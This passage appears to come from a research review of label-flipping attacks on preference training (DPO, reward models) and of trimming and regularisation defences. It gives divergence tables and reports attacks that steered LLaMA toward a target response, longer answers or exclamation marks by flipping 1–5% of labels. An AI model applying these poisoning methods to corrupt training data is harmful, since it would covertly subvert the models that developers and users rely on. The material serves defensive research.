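Yang and colleagues also varied the number of targeted flips on SHP, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, using three random seeds and 6,000 training pairs from each dataset. They set all the reference policy's weights to zero, so the penalty no longer pulled towards weights fitted to clean labels. They measured divergence over only the two responses in each held-out pair, which makes the values smaller than in the main experiment.

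| Data set | Labels flipped | DPO | Regularised DPO | Trim-K | Regularised Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| HH-RLHF | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

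At a 5% flip rate, the regularised methods did at least twice as badly as no defence. At 10%, they did about as well as no defence on SHP and worse on the other two data sets. From 20% upwards they clearly helped, which shows that the benefit in the main experiment did not depend entirely on a clean reference policy. Adding trimming to the penalty made very little difference at any flip rate, and on HH-RLHF at 20% it made the result slightly worse.

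All the small attacks tried to reverse the whole policy. Flipping 5% of the labels left 67% to 70% of the target gradient uncancelled, so much of the apparent safety at low flip rates may come from the choice of such an ambitious target. An adversary with 300 flips would probably do better to target one topic or one response, but this experiment did not test that.

A defender rarely knows the number of flips, so Yang and colleagues fixed a targeted attack at 20% and varied the assumed budget K from 0% to 32%. The divergence of unregularised Trim-K rose from 0.074 with no trimming to 0.089 at the highest K on SHP, and from 0.082 to 0.110 on HH-RLHF. The choice of K mattered little with regularisation, as divergence fell only from 0.039 to 0.036 on SHP and hardly changed on HH-RLHF.

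They then chose K by comparing each trained policy with the clean one on 500 held-out pairs. For unregularised Trim-K, no trimming worked best in eight of nine runs. For the regularised version, trimming 32% worked best, also in eight of nine runs, although this was well above the true flip rate. A real defender cannot choose K this way, because it requires the clean policy.

Overestimating K does the most harm when there has been no attack. On clean labels in the main experiment, an assumed budget of 48,000 gave a divergence of 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K, which keeps some information from every pair.

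### A small nonlinear policy

To see whether the results depend on a log-linear policy, Yang and colleagues replaced the linear head with a network that has one hidden layer of eight units. They reduced the frozen SHP features to 32 dimensions by random projection and trained on 6,000 pairs. A flip's shift vector now depends on the current weights, so they calculated the trimming scores once, at the reference policy. With 30% targeted flips, the average divergences over three seeds were:

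| Method | Scores calculated once | Scores updated every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.213 | n/a |
| Regularised DPO | 0.141 | n/a |
| Trim-K | 0.297 | 0.294 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.115 | 0.106 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| Regularised Soft-Trim-K | 0.128 | 0.122 |

The methods rank in the same order as in the log-linear case, but trimming helps more here, reducing the divergence by 18.7% relative to regularised DPO. The size of that gain is uncertain because there were three seeds and the two methods had standard deviations of 0.013 and 0.019. The scores calculated at the start covered 40.9% of the flipped pairs, and updating them raised this to only 41.5% for regularised Trim-K by the last update.

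This network has fewer than 300 adjustable weights, and the text encoder underneath it stays frozen. In a fully trained language model the features would change as well, so the test provides little evidence about such models.

### Targeted flips in language models

Experiments on full language models have tested other defences against narrower attacks. Wu and colleagues, whose attack on a LLaMA reward model defeated every defence they tried, also trained language models using poisoned reward models. Flipping 1% of the labels raised the rate at which the model picked a randomly chosen target response from less than 1% to 93%. They did not test whether a defence would reduce this rate.

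The attack flips the pairs whose rejected response is most similar to the target response. This rule does not favour pairs with long difference vectors, so Trim-K would have no particular tendency to remove the flipped pairs. The adversary also does not need to see all the data. In the tests on simulated robots and Atari games, the attack's success fell fairly slowly as Wu and colleagues hid more of the data set from the adversary.

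Wang and colleagues made LLaMA write longer responses by flipping 5% of the labels. For comparison, they also tried a cruder attack that flipped the same number of labels, chosen at random from the pairs in which the labeller had preferred the shorter response. The model trained with the cruder attack wrote longer responses than the clean model 57% of the time, compared with 73% for the full attack, but it also gave harmful responses more often (13.7% compared with 9.9%). The full attack, which was more selective, was therefore both more effective and harder to notice. A variant that favoured exclamation marks raised the measure of their frequency from 1.7% to 76.3%.

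Robust DPO has done better in language-model tests with untargeted flips. Xu and colleagues, who developed FA-DPO, flipped labels with a probability that depended on the pair. Ordinary DPO and SimPO lost performance fastest as the flip rate rose, while robust DPO, conservative DPO and ROPO held up moderately well. FA-DPO did best at every rate, but the flips were of the kind its model assumes. These results are consistent with robust DPO's failure in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, because flips that only weaken the correct preferences leave the signed sum pointing in roughly the right direction.

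Wu and colleagues recommend collecting many labels for each pair and taking the majority vote, though they did not test this. Where people agree, it would make the labels harder for an adversary to corrupt. But if one of three labellers is dishonest and honest labellers split 70–30 on a pair, the two honest votes disagree 42% of the time, and the dishonest vote decides the label.
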